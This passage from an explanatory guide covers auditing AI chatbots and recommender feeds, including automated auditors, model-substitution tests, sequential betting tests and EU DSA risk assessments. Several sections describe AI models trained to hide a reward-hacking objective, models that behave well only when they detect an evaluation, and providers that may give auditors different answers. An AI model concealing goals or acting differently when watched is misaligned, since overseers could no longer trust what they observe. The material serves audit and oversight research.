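GPT-4o did worse on OpenAI's everyday prompts than in the outside audit's adversarial conversations, probably because OpenAI counted even a 5 out of 7 as a failure. A departure rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the prompts and the pass mark, and neither audit estimates how often ordinary users encounter violations. Comparing models within one audit is safer. In both audits, newer models did better than GPT-4o, but the outside auditors could not tell whether the improvement came from training on the rules, better training in general or models recognising that they were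 being tested.

### How far to trust an automated auditor

The adversarial conversations came from Petri, an open-source tool that uses one language model to simulate a user and try to provoke bad behaviour in another. Anthropic developed it because the range of possible behaviours is too large for people to test by hand.

Violations flagged by an automated auditor still need human review. *Offscript* (Clark, Bai and Mitra, 2025) used GPT-5 Mini to test whether a chatbot followed 65 sets of instructions that Reddit users had written for their own chatbots. The auditor flagged at least one violation for 84.6% of the sets. Two people reviewed the flagged conversations. Both confirmed a violation in 22.2% of cases, and at least one did in 48.1%. Some violations were artificial. In one, the user's instructions called for Australian spelling, and the chatbot used American spellings only because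 the auditor had explicitly asked for them.

Human ratings may not be a much more reliable standard than those of an AI judge model. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran 810 simulated mental-health conversations with nine chatbots. Ratings from 27 clinicians correlated more strongly with the judge model's ratings (0.49) than with each other's (0.41).

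Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest risk score, 1.02 out of 10, but Anthropic models had played both the user and the judge. When GPT-5 took over both roles, Claude's score rose to 1.9. Weilnhammer and colleagues say this rules out favouritism because 1.9 was still below the other chatbots' scores. But those scores came from the original audit, so a fair comparison would require using GPT-5 in both roles for all nine chatbots.

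### The search for a hidden objective

None of these audits shows whether a model has an aim that its developer would not publish. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have such an aim. It was a form of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the scoring used during training instead of doing what the user wants. They also trained the model to conceal this objective, then asked four teams that did not know the objective to investigate the model.

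Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four teams found the objective. The fourth, which did not, had only API access, without the model's weights or training data, according to Goyal and colleagues. Training data can reveal an objective directly even when the finished model has learned not to mention it. But only one team was limited to API access, so its failure could also reflect a lack of skill or bad luck.

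Human teams can't repeat such a search once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues automated it. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, combining each of 14 hidden behaviours with two methods of implanting it and two methods of training the model not to reveal it. The behaviours ranged from constant flattery to a subtle preference for Russia's interests. An investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. An attempt succeeded if any of the investigator's ten final guesses was right.

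| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat and the auditor's own system prompts | 35.5% |
| Chat plus summaries of Petri conversations | 30.9% |
| Chat plus a helper model that starts texts for the audited model to continue | 58.0% |

Tools that examined the model's internal activity helped with some models but did worse overall than the best black-box tools. This is consistent with the 2025 experiment, because the automated investigator had no access to the training data and often failed to use good evidence. The investigator could also do things an ordinary chat window doesn't allow, such as making a model write the user's side of a conversation. Some models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, which chatting rarely exposed. When made to write the user's side, these models invented users who worked at Anthropic. With that clue, the investigator found the behaviour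 in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts, depending on the model.

The success rates are a poor guide to real audits, because an auditor who publishes ten accusations and gets only one right has no defensible finding. On the hardest group of models, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Some planted behaviours may also have been too weak to find. *AuditBench* includes smaller models based on Qwen3-14B, and *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 of them. Only seven showed their planted behaviour in more than half of the relevant tests and clearly more often than the original Qwen model.

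### Why behaviour does not settle the policy

Even a perfect record of a chatbot's answers can fit several policies. Suppose a chatbot refuses every time a simulated 15-year-old asks for the dose of a medicine. At least two rules would explain this, and they differ on other prompts:

| Prompt | Rule A: refuse all questions about doses | Rule B: refuse all medical questions from under-18s |
|---|---|---|
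| A 15-year-old asks for a dose | Refuses | Refuses |
| A 40-year-old asks for a dose | Refuses | Answers |
| A 15-year-old asks how vaccines work | Answers | Refuses |

The second and third prompts can distinguish rule A from rule B. But if the chatbot answers both prompts, the auditor needs a third rule, such as refusing only dose questions from under-18s. Other rules will fit the same answers too, because any finite set of prompts leaves others untested.

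Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, states the problem formally. Two policies, θ and θ′, are indistinguishable under a test if they give every possible set of results D the same probability:

P(D | θ) = P(D | θ′)

If a model responds to signs that it is being tested, a policy of always behaving well produces the same test results as a policy of behaving well only in tests. An auditor cannot tell the two apart by repeating the same test. Santos-Grueiro trained a small Llama model to comply when a prompt openly signalled an evaluation and to behave differently when the signal was only implied. This proves that such a model can exist, but not that any company has released one.

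The same difficulty applies to high scores on tests based on a published rulebook, because most sensible rulebooks agree on easy cases. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) used test questions based on a constitution for AI models. A Qwen model that had not seen the constitution answered 94.2% of a sample correctly, compared with 98.3% when it was given the text. A score of 94% would therefore be almost no evidence that a company had trained its model on that document.

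Auditors learn more from questions where plausible rules would lead to different answers. *MedConstBench* (2026) tested ten models on medical ethics under four different constitutions. Scores for beneficence, or acting in the patient's interest, were already high and barely changed. Scores for autonomy and justice changed the most, so questions about a patient's right to refuse treatment would probably distinguish constitutions better. Auditors should also let the chatbot write its own answers, because multiple-choice tests can miss decisions such as asking the user for clarification (Razeghi, *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, 2026).

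Other evidence can rule out explanations that prompts cannot:

- **Realistic conversations** make it harder for a model to recognise a test. For a later version of Petri, Anthropic added specific names and places and removed wording that implied nobody was watching.
- **Real conversations** are better still, but companies hold them. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI took past conversations without identifying details, had the new model rewrite the final answer and measured how often problems appeared, as OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking* explains.
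- **Training data and model weights** can expose an objective that the model conceals, as in the 2025 experiment.
- **A dated history of the system prompt** lets an auditor compare answers before and after a change. Chan attributes Grok's frequent antisemitic comments in July 2025 to an unauthorised change to its system prompt. Without such a record, an outsider could have seen the comments but not whether they came from new instructions or a newly trained model.

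## Checking that the system tested is the one people use

Suppose an auditor finds in March that a chatbot recommends fasting in 10% of its answers to teenagers who ask about losing weight. When the auditor publishes the finding in June, it may not describe what teenagers receive, for any of three reasons:

- The company changed the chatbot during the audit or after it.
- The auditor reached the chatbot through a reseller, which ran a cheaper model under the same name.
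- The company treated the auditor's questions differently from those of ordinary users.

Even if none of these happened, an auditor who used the API still has to show that the result holds in the app.

### Repeating fixed questions to detect changes

An auditor can detect many changes to a system by asking it the same few questions throughout the audit. The questions don't have to concern the suspected harm, because the auditor is only using them to check whether the system still responds as it did at the start.

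In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the one-letter prompt "x" every hour to 189 API endpoints, each of which is one provider's service for one model. They recorded the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. These probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, so the researchers compared the average of 24 readings with the average of the next 24. They reported only shifts far outside an endpoint's usual variation.

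In more than four months they found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. They found none in OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The average was 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. At that rate, there is about a 9% chance that an endpoint will change during a six-week audit, and about a 50% chance that at least one will change if the audit covers seven endpoints.

The researchers asked four providers about some of the earlier shifts. Two did not reply and two said they could not share details, so the causes remain unknown. Either new hardware or a new model can shift the probabilities, and a small shift may make no difference to users. An auditor who detects a shift should therefore repeat the main questions. If the answers have changed too, the auditor can report results from before and after the shift separately.

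*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes to a model using only the text of its answers. Only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers, return probabilities. The method uses prompts on which a model is almost evenly split between two first words, because even a tiny change to the model can shift that split. If the split is exactly even, three answers to the same prompt will all start with the same word 25% of the time. With five such prompts, this will happen on all five only about once in 1,000 checks.

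Researchers checked 53 model endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. A public changelog confirmed one, showing that Together AI had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different, larger one. Changes can also be accidental. In 2025, infrastructure faults at Anthropic degraded some of Claude's answers for weeks before anyone identified the faults. At their peak, the faults affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

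These methods need settings that an ordinary app doesn't offer. In an app, the auditor can ask normal questions many times and compare how often each kind of answer appears. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing which brands chatbots recommend, adopts a standard industry measure for this, the population stability index:

index = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

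Companies often treat a population stability index below 0.1 as stable, but that threshold can miss large increases in rare harms. If the share of harmful answers triples from 1% to 3%, the index is only about 0.02.

On a feed, the auditor can run the same script with new accounts, but the available videos will have changed. Such changes also complicated the repeat of the earlier TikTok audits.

### Continuous testing by betting

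An auditor who monitors a system for months will want to check the results as they arrive. Ordinary significance tests don't allow this, because false alarms accumulate. If the auditor runs a new test at the 5% level every week, a compliant system has a 93% chance of setting off at least one false alarm in a year. The auditor could make each test stricter than the last, but *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) found that this made real unfairness slower to detect.

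They recommend a method in which the auditor places imaginary bets against the claim that the system complies. Suppose the null hypothesis is that at most 1% of a feed's items are harmful. The auditor starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it after every item by a factor that Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, write as:

factor = 1 + λ(X − m)

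X is 1 for a harmful item and 0 for a harmless one, m is the 1% limit, and λ is the size of the bet. With λ = 10, a harmful item multiplies the stake by 1 + 10 × 0.99 = 10.9, and a harmless one by 1 − 10 × 0.01 = 0.9. If exactly 1% of items are harmful, the bet is fair, because the average factor is 0.01 × 10.9 + 0.99 × 0.9 = 1. If fewer are harmful, the auditor loses on average.

The auditor rejects the null hypothesis when the stake passes 20. In this example, items 5 and 16 are harmful:

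| Items | Result | Stake afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Harmless | 0.66 |
| 5 | Harmful | 7.2 |
| 6–15 | Harmless | 2.5 |
| 16 | Harmful | 27 |

The auditor can stop at item 16 and report that the harmful share exceeds 1%. If the null hypothesis is true, the stake has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however long the audit lasts (Ville's inequality). The false-positive rate therefore stays at or below 5% even if the auditor checks after every item.

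The size of the bet determines which violations the auditor can find. With λ = 10, the stake tends to grow only if more than about 4% of items are harmful. A feed with 2% harmful items breaks the limit, but the stake will usually shrink. A smaller bet, λ = 1, suits that case, but the stake then takes roughly 800 items on average to reach 20. The auditor may change λ during the test, as long as each bet depends only on earlier items.

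A fixed bet is also slow to detect a later change. After 100 harmless items, the stake in the example would have fallen to 0.00003, and it would take a long time to recover even if harmful items suddenly became more common. Chugg and colleagues used a rule that adjusts each bet to past results. In one experiment, they replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 steps, and the test detected the change without exceeding its false-positive limit.

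The guarantee requires each item to have at most a 1% chance of being harmful, whatever came before it. A real feed can break this condition by showing harmful videos in bursts, in which case two in a row may not be evidence of a high overall share. Taking one item from each of many accounts avoids this problem. Labelling errors can also undermine the guarantee. A classifier that wrongly flags 3% of harmless videos would eventually lead the auditor to reject the null hypothesis for a completely harmless feed, so a person should confirm each flagged item before it counts.

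Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, used a test based on betting to compare a chatbot's current behaviour with its earlier behaviour. They retrained three open models to remove their safeguards, then scored the toxicity of the original and altered models' answers to the same prompts. For Llama 3, the test detected almost 80% of the slightest alterations within 2,000 prompts, and larger ones within a few hundred. The false alarm rate stayed below 5%. The auditor can set a tolerance so that small shifts don't trigger an alarm.

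### Comparing a model with a reference copy

A provider can save money by running a smaller model than the one it advertises, or a "quantised" copy, which stores the model's weights less precisely. An auditor can check for this with a model equality test, which compares the provider's answers with those of a copy known to be genuine.

The rank-based uniformity test, from Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, works as follows:

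1. Run a genuine copy of the model on the auditor's own computer.
2. Take 100 prompts from real conversations. Send each one once to the provider and 100 times to the genuine copy.
3. Score every answer by how unexpected its words are to the genuine copy.
4. For each prompt, find where the provider's score ranks among the copy's 100 scores.
5. Test whether the 100 ranks are spread evenly.

If the provider runs the same model, each of its 100 answers is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so about 20 should fall in the top fifth. If 45 do, the provider's answers are systematically less expected than the genuine model's.

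Zhu and colleagues set the false-positive rate at 5% and varied the share of requests that went to a substitute from none to all. These are the average detection rates across that range:

| Substitute | Average detection rate |
|---|---|
| Same model with hidden instructions to ignore its safeguards | 86–90% |
| Heavily quantised copy (4-bit) | 39–64% |
| Lightly quantised copy (8-bit) | 5–13% |

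The test flagged two of the three lightly quantised models in about 5% of trials, no more often than it should flag a genuine model. It flagged genuine models running on a different type of graphics chip in 6–9% of trials, slightly more than the intended 5%. At two commercial providers, it flagged Llama 3.2 3B in at least 96% of trials. Those providers may have used another version of the model, or different software or settings.

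This test works only for open-weight models, because closed models such as ChatGPT and Claude have no public reference copy. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses the maker's official API as the reference instead. The method uses questions about obscure numerical facts at the edge of a model's knowledge, and keeps those the model answers the same way every time, even if the answer is wrong. Another model is unlikely to make all the same mistakes.

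For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the researchers kept 224 questions. When they put these to the official API again, 1.3% of the answers differed from the stored ones. To allow for sampling error, they assumed a genuine service might differ on up to about 4.4%. One reseller differed on 5.4% of the questions, which could be chance, but another differed on 43.8%, which is too many to be chance.

Across 16 models, the method caught all 155 substitutions in which a model of the same price class or a cheaper one replaced the advertised model. It raised no false alarms in 44 tests of genuine models, 16 at first and 28 later, but with so few tests the actual rate could still be as high as 7%. The most expensive audit, of GPT-6 Astra, cost about $0.67, excluding the cost of preparing the questions. In a field test of 28 endpoints at six resellers, the method flagged seven, while chance alone would explain only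 one or two. Six of the seven claimed to offer Claude.

A betting test can reduce the number of queries needed to detect a substituted model. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), such a test needed about 28 queries on average to detect a smaller model from the same family and about 68 to detect a different model. But when Fang and colleagues tried the main, fixed-length version of that paper's method, it raised false alarms for four of 16 genuine models.

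None of these tests can show that a closed model's maker serves the model it names. If OpenAI replaced a model but kept the name, its official API would give the new model's answers, and so would a reseller that forwards requests to that API, so the two would still match. An outsider can only show that OpenAI's answers differ from those it gave earlier.

### When an auditor may receive different answers

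A company may give an auditor different answers from those it gives users. An auditor can seldom detect this from the answers alone. In the simulation by Goyal and colleagues, a detector that saw only a model's predictions did no better than guessing.

Audits are easier to manipulate when the model is more flexible. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, 2024) studies audits that estimate a property such as the gap between two groups' approval rates. With a simple model, an auditor can choose informative questions, because each answer limits how the model could respond to others. A model flexible enough to fit any data could give the auditor the same answers and behave in any way elsewhere. The paper proves that for such models, no method of choosing questions does better than picking them at random. Experiments with models of increasing capacity supported this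 result. Large language models and modern ranking systems are highly flexible, so an auditor should not assume that a few well-chosen questions reveal how the system responds to others.

One check is to collect answers through ordinary accounts before telling the company about the audit, then repeat the questions openly. If 5% of answers are harmful in the unannounced test and 2% in the announced one, the auditor needs about 585 independent answers from each to detect the difference with 80% power. The two tests should overlap in time if possible, because an update between them could produce the same difference.

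Auditors can also compare their results with an independent source, which *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) lists as a defence. Data donated by users can be that source. If body-image videos make up 2% of what synthetic accounts registered as 16-year-olds receive, but 6% of what real 16-year-olds receive, the platform may be treating the synthetic accounts differently. But real teenagers also search, like and follow, which could explain the whole gap. The comparison is fairer for chatbots, because volunteers can ask the auditor's exact questions in their own accounts, on the same day and with memory off.

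Independent records can also supply questions to which the auditor already knows the true answer. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) calculates how likely such questions are to expose altered answers. In the simplest case, a company alters a share a of its answers without knowing which ones the auditor can check. With k checks, the chance of catching at least one alteration is:

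chance = 1 − (1 − a)ᵏ

If the company alters 5% of its answers, 20 checks will catch it 64% of the time and 60 checks 95% of the time. If it alters only 0.5%, 60 checks will catch it 26% of the time. These figures hold only if genuine answers never vary, so an auditor testing a chatbot should use questions that it answers the same way every time for ordinary users' accounts.

A regulator with access to company records could choose what to inspect after the system has answered. *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (2026) proposes this for a network of computers that run AI models. The network logs a receipt for every completed job, and a random number published afterwards determines which jobs an auditor examines, so nobody can know in advance which answers will be inspected.

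A mismatch in any of these checks does not prove deception, because the company may have put the auditor's accounts in a different experimental group.

### Keeping a record that others can check

Other researchers can investigate a disputed finding only if the auditor saved enough at the time. Each run needs its own record:

| Record | What to save | What it helps to check later |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Start and end of the run, with the time zone | Whether an update, outage or news event coincided with the result |
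| Version label | The model name and app version shown, and any identifier the API returned | Whether two results came from systems with the same label |
| Account state | Declared age, country, language, device, subscription, memory setting and all earlier actions | Whether the account's history could explain the result |
| Raw output | The full answer or feed, with links, positions, refusals and error messages | Whether the auditor labelled the content correctly |
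| Code | Scripts, prompts, the labelling model's version and instructions, and the analysis | Whether the same steps give the same result |

A version label alone is weak evidence, since a provider can change a model without renaming it. The record should therefore also include the answers to the fixed questions. For an open-weight model, the auditor can also save the settings and a digest of the weights. A digest is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if the file changes.

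The auditor can also publish a digest of its own records each day, on the day it collects them, so that anyone can later confirm that the records have not changed. The records can stay private, which matters when they contain donated data. They should include failed and excluded runs, because a digest can't show that a run is missing if the auditor never recorded it.

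## Judging disclosures about ranking, risk assessments and paid audits

An auditor can compare a well-documented finding with what the company has published about the same system. In the EU, that includes a description of how the feed ranks items, a risk assessment and a report by an auditor the company hired. In the body-image audit, the auditor would want to know whether the platform had already measured how often its feed shows such videos to 16-year-olds.

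### Testing a list of ranking parameters

Article 27 of the DSA requires online platforms to state the "main parameters" of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, in plain language. Platforms must name the most significant criteria, give the reasons for their relative importance and explain any options users have to change the parameters. They don't have to publish weights or other numbers.

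An auditor can test such a list with synthetic accounts. Suppose a platform names likes, follows and watch time, in that order. The auditor runs groups of accounts that each do only one of these things with cooking videos, then measures how much of their feeds is about cooking:

| What the accounts do | Share of cooking videos |
|---|---|
| Only scroll | 5.0% |
| Only scroll (duplicate group) | 5.8% |
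| Like cooking videos | 9.0% |
| Follow cooks | 5.5% |
| Watch cooking videos for longer | 14.0% |

Following has no effect distinguishable from noise, and watching has a stronger effect than liking, so the list looks wrong on two points. The auditor should also vary factors that the platform doesn't mention, such as declared age, because a list can mislead by omitting a factor.

It is hard to prove that a platform has listed its ranking parameters in the wrong order, because "importance" can mean either a parameter's weight or how much it adds to a typical score. X's 2023 weights counted a reply 27 times as much as a like. If a like is worth 1 point, a 10% chance of a like adds 0.10 to a post's score, while a 0.1% chance of a reply adds only 0.027. X could truthfully list replies first because of their weight, or likes first because they contribute more to a typical score. An auditor should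 find out which meaning the platform intended before accusing it of an error.

### Checking "why am I seeing this" explanations

Some platforms also explain individual recommendations. These explanations are easier to test because the auditor has a complete log of what each synthetic account has done. Mousavi and colleagues checked TikTok's explanations with accounts that liked videos, shared them, followed their creators or did none of these. According to Mosnar and colleagues' summary of the results, many explanations were generic, such as a video's popularity in the user's country. TikTok attributed other recommendations to actions that the account had never taken, such as commenting on a similar video.

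An auditor could repeat the test as follows:

1. Create accounts that each take one kind of action, such as liking, and some that only scroll.
2. Save the explanation for every recommended video.
3. Count the explanations that cite an action missing from the account's log.
4. Count those that would fit any account in the country.
5. Where an explanation cites a real action, clone the account without that action and compare how often similar videos appear.

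If 30 of 400 explanations cite a comment but none of the accounts ever commented, at least 7.5% of the explanations are false. The true share may be higher, because an explanation may cite a similar video that the account really liked but that had nothing to do with the recommendation. Step 5 can detect this problem across many videos, but rarely for a single one, because even identical accounts receive very different feeds.

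A false explanation is evidence that TikTok misinforms users about its ranking, but it doesn't reveal why TikTok recommended the video or what the ranking rule favours. The study by Mousavi and colleagues also predates the DSA's rules, so TikTok may have improved its explanations since.

### Using published code to check a claim

X's published code is more detailed than a list of parameters, but an auditor can't determine what users see from it without the working weights and the ranking model. Even with both, the auditor would need the posts available at the time and the user's history, because the same rule produces different feeds for different people.

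Code is more useful for finding contradictions. The September 2025 version of X's code dropped posts older than 48 hours. If a recording panel had found many three-day-old posts in the For You feed that month, that would have been good evidence that X was not running the published code. Finding none would have been weaker evidence that X was running it, since many other rules also favour recent posts.

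### The yearly cycle of assessment and audit

The DSA's rules on systemic risk deal with the harm a ranking rule may do, and they follow a yearly cycle:

| Article | What has to happen | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| 34 | Assess systemic risks at least once a year, and before launching features likely to have a critical effect on them | The company |
| 35 | Take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks | The company |
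| 37 | Audit compliance with the DSA at least once a year | A firm that the company hires |
| 42 | Publish the risk assessment, the measures and the audit report within three months of receiving the audit report | The company |

Panigutti and colleagues explain that the risk assessment must consider the company's recommender systems, content moderation, enforcement of its terms, advertising systems and use of data. If the audit result is not fully positive, the company has a month to say how it will follow the auditor's recommendations or why it won't. It may remove confidential information from the public versions of these documents, so regulators can see more than outsiders.

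The public reports also contain old data by the time they appear. When Scott and Jahangir (2026) reviewed the latest batch on 1 December, in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, some of TikTok's figures were 8 to 20 months old, covering April 2025 to March 2026. An auditor should compare a finding with the report for the same period, which may not be out yet.

### A checklist for reading a risk assessment

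A risk assessment can run to hundreds of pages without measuring the risk. Four questions help a reader judge the evidence:

| Question | Weak evidence | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Did the company measure exposure? | The number of videos it removed | The share of 13- to 17-year-olds whose feed contained ten or more body-image videos in a day |
| Did it assess the ranking rule itself? | One rating for all harms from using the app | Exposure in the personalised feed compared with a feed without profiling |
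| Did it test its mitigations? | The number of people who switched on a safety tool | Exposure with and without the tool, in groups chosen at random |
| Could someone else reproduce the numbers? | A rating of "medium" | The definition, period, total and method behind each figure |

According to *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026), TikTok's 2025 risk assessment acknowledged that watching similar videos repeatedly may harm people's well-being, even if every video follows the platform's rules. But the assessment gave little information about what the feed shows after someone watches the first such video, so readers can't learn from it how often similar videos follow or whether they become more extreme.

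TikTok also gave a single set of ratings to "Online Engagement Risks", a broad category that includes dangerous challenges and social comparison as well as repeated exposure. It rated the severity as medium-high, the probability as likely, and the overall risk as medium-high before mitigation and medium afterwards. These ratings don't show how much of the risk comes from the ranking rule, or whether repeated exposure is a greater danger for minors than for adults.

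A more basic problem is that TikTok's evidence for the lower rating after mitigation doesn't show whether the mitigations work. Its main measure against repeated exposure is "dispersion", which is supposed to stop the feed from recommending a series of similar videos on sensitive themes. TikTok didn't disclose how much repetition it tolerates. As evidence, it cited removals of videos that broke its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But dispersion applies to videos that TikTok allows, so the number of removals can't show whether it works. For the tools that users control, TikTok reported how many people had adopted them but not whether their feeds changed.

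TikTok seems to have had the means to run a better test. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) describes an internal review, first reported by Bloomberg, of a control group of about 10% of users. This group did not receive design changes intended to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. Suppose 1.2% of the control group saw ten or more videos about sadness in a day, compared with 0.9% of other users. If TikTok had assigned people to the groups at random, it could have reported that the changes reduced this kind of exposure by a quarter.

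Such tests can also lead to deaths. A 16-year-old boy in the control group killed himself in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. A company could reduce the danger by comparing two versions of a protection, or by excluding minors from any group that receives no protection.

### The Commission's case against TikTok's feed

On 6 November 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's For You feed breaches the DSA, objecting to both TikTok's risk assessment and its mitigations (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*). The more a user interacts with one kind of content, the more of it the feed recommends. The Commission calls the result a "rabbit hole" and considers it harmful when the videos concern subjects such as sadness, isolation or body image. In February, it had made a similar preliminary finding about TikTok's assessment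 of features such as infinite scroll and autoplay (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026).

According to Martin, officials said they obtained TikTok's internal documents and data, and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They deliberately chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, including some from the "what I eat in a day" trend. One official said they hadn't needed the exact algorithm. This supports the view that auditors can study a visible pattern of exposure without white-box access, although few outside auditors could obtain the internal documents.

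Officials said TikTok had identified some of the risks in its own assessments but had not analysed them properly. They also concluded that its tools for escaping a rabbit hole don't work, because dispersion was ineffective, refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and the "Not interested" button stopped working after a while. In the cloned-account experiment described earlier, by contrast, the button reduced a topic's share of the feed, at least until the accounts started watching the topic again.

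TikTok rejected the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gives users direct and intuitive control over what they see, according to The Express Tribune's *EU charges TikTok over harmful algorithmic 'rabbit hole' effects* (2026). A final decision against TikTok could bring a fine of up to 6% of its global annual turnover. The Commission wants TikTok to base its feed more on what users explicitly say they want, make its controls easier to use, and test its algorithm regularly.

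Outsiders can't yet judge the dispute over whether TikTok's tools work. The Commission keeps its specific testing methods secret to stop platforms from gaming them, so nobody else can reproduce the results. The figure of 20,000 videos also doesn't measure how many users receive long series of similar videos. The complaint about the risk assessment is easier to check, because anyone can read the public version and see that it contains little measurement of repeated exposure. TikTok could still answer that complaint by producing unpublished measurements.

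### How company-paid auditors work

Auditors hired under Article 37 can examine much that outside researchers can't. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) requires the company to give them, before testing begins, a description of its internal controls, its measurements and the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance. The company must then give them access to the necessary data, staff, premises and test environments. The auditors may also test the live service, for example by scraping it or trying to provoke failures.

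They have to reach a "reasonable level of assurance", meaning high but not absolute confidence, and draw one of three conclusions about each obligation:

- Positive: the company complies.
- Positive with comments: the company complies, but the auditor has remarks or suggests improvements.
- Negative: the company does not comply.

A conclusion of "positive with comments" deserves a close reading because the comments may describe the main problem. The auditor has to use it when the company meets its own benchmarks but the auditor has remarks about those benchmarks. Suppose a platform sets a limit of 50 similar videos in a row for teenagers and keeps to it. The auditor might find the platform compliant and comment that 50 is far too many.

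Auditors may examine samples instead of complete records, but they must justify each sample's size and how they drew it. For personalised systems, the regulation suggests sampling from different groups of users or stating the margin of error. Suppose 8% of a platform's users are minors and a safety setting fails for 5% of them. A random sample of 100 accounts would contain about eight minors, and there is a 66% chance that the setting would work for all eight and the auditor would miss the failure. If the auditor separately samples 60 minors, that chance falls to about 5%.

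### The audit-risk formula

Before choosing their methods, auditors have to estimate the audit risk, which is the risk of reaching a wrong conclusion. The regulation divides it into three parts:

- Inherent risk is the risk of non-compliance that comes from the nature of the service, its use and the obligation itself.
- Control risk is the risk that the company's own checks fail to prevent, or find and correct, a misstatement in time.
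- Detection risk is the risk that the auditor's work misses a relevant misstatement.

A "misstatement" includes any omission or error in what the company tells the auditor, whether or not it is deliberate. Financial auditors commonly combine the three parts by multiplying them:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Suppose the auditor accepts an audit risk of 5% and estimates the inherent risk at 80% and the control risk at 50%. The highest acceptable detection risk is:

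detection risk = 0.05 / (0.80 × 0.50) = 0.125

The tests may therefore miss a problem at most 12.5% of the time. This limit determines how many records the auditor has to check. If a problem affects a share s of all records and the auditor draws n of them at random, the chance of missing it is (1 − s)ⁿ, so:

n = ln(detection risk) / ln(1 − s)

For a problem that affects 2% of records, the auditor's opinion of the company's controls makes a large difference:

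| Control risk | Highest acceptable detection risk | Records to check |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (the controls are worthless) | 6.25% | 138 |
| 50% | 12.5% | 103 |
| 10% (the controls are very good) | 62.5% | 24 |

An auditor who trusts the company's controls can do about a sixth as much testing as one who doesn't. Much of the evidence about those controls comes from the company, so a reader should check whether the auditor tested them or mainly read descriptions of them.

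An audit risk of 5% means that 5% of all audits miss a problem, so the share of clean audits that are wrong can be higher. In 100 audits with the risks above, an average of 40 companies have a problem that their own controls did not correct, and the auditors find 35 of these and miss 5. If there are no false alarms, 65 audits come back clean and 5 of those (7.7%) are wrong. All these figures depend on estimates of inherent and control risk, which nobody can measure precisely.

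### The 2026 reports and audits

Child safety is prominent in the 2026 reports. Scott and Jahangir found that, unlike in 2025, most companies compared their procedures with the Commission's July 2025 guidelines on protecting minors. Meta said it had "fully integrated" them. Snapchat added to its assessment the risks of children under 13 getting access to the app and of criminals recruiting minors, but neither company's statement measures what children experience.

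Companies also wrote more about generative AI. Google added the risks that people will turn to AI when thinking about suicide and that they will form unhealthy relationships with chatbots. X acknowledged that AI makes it cheaper to produce fake intimate images, but mostly treated these images as coming from elsewhere. The Commission was already investigating whether X's own chatbot, Grok, had generated such images without people's consent. X's assessment is weak on the second question in the checklist because it includes little about the risk from X's own system.

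TikTok reported that it had labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, about 70% of them automatically. Scott and Jahangir note that it was unclear whether this figure covered all such videos on the platform. Without the total number of AI-generated videos, the count can't show whether the labelling works. TikTok would have labelled about 76% of them if users had posted 100 million, but less than 8% if they had posted a billion.

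Scott and Jahangir's publication, Tech Policy Press, has built a searchable library of the reports that links each passage to the page where it appears. The search matches exact words and can miss text in tables and scanned documents. An auditor who finds no result for "rabbit hole" should also try terms such as "concentrated content", and read the relevant chapter before claiming that a company ignored the subject.

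The clearest disagreement between a company and its auditor concerned Pornhub. In its risk assessment, the company again refused to introduce site-wide age verification, arguing that it would push people towards less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected this argument and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. The negative rating did not by itself change the company's policy. In November, Pornhub and other large pornography sites were negotiating with the Commission to avoid bigger fines, according to Urfi's (2026) report for the Hungarian news site 444, *Az Európai Bizottsággal alkudoznak a nagy pornóoldalak, hogy elkerüljék a nagyobb bírságokat*. The Commission considered the sites' age restrictions too easy to get around.

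### Independence and missing benchmarks

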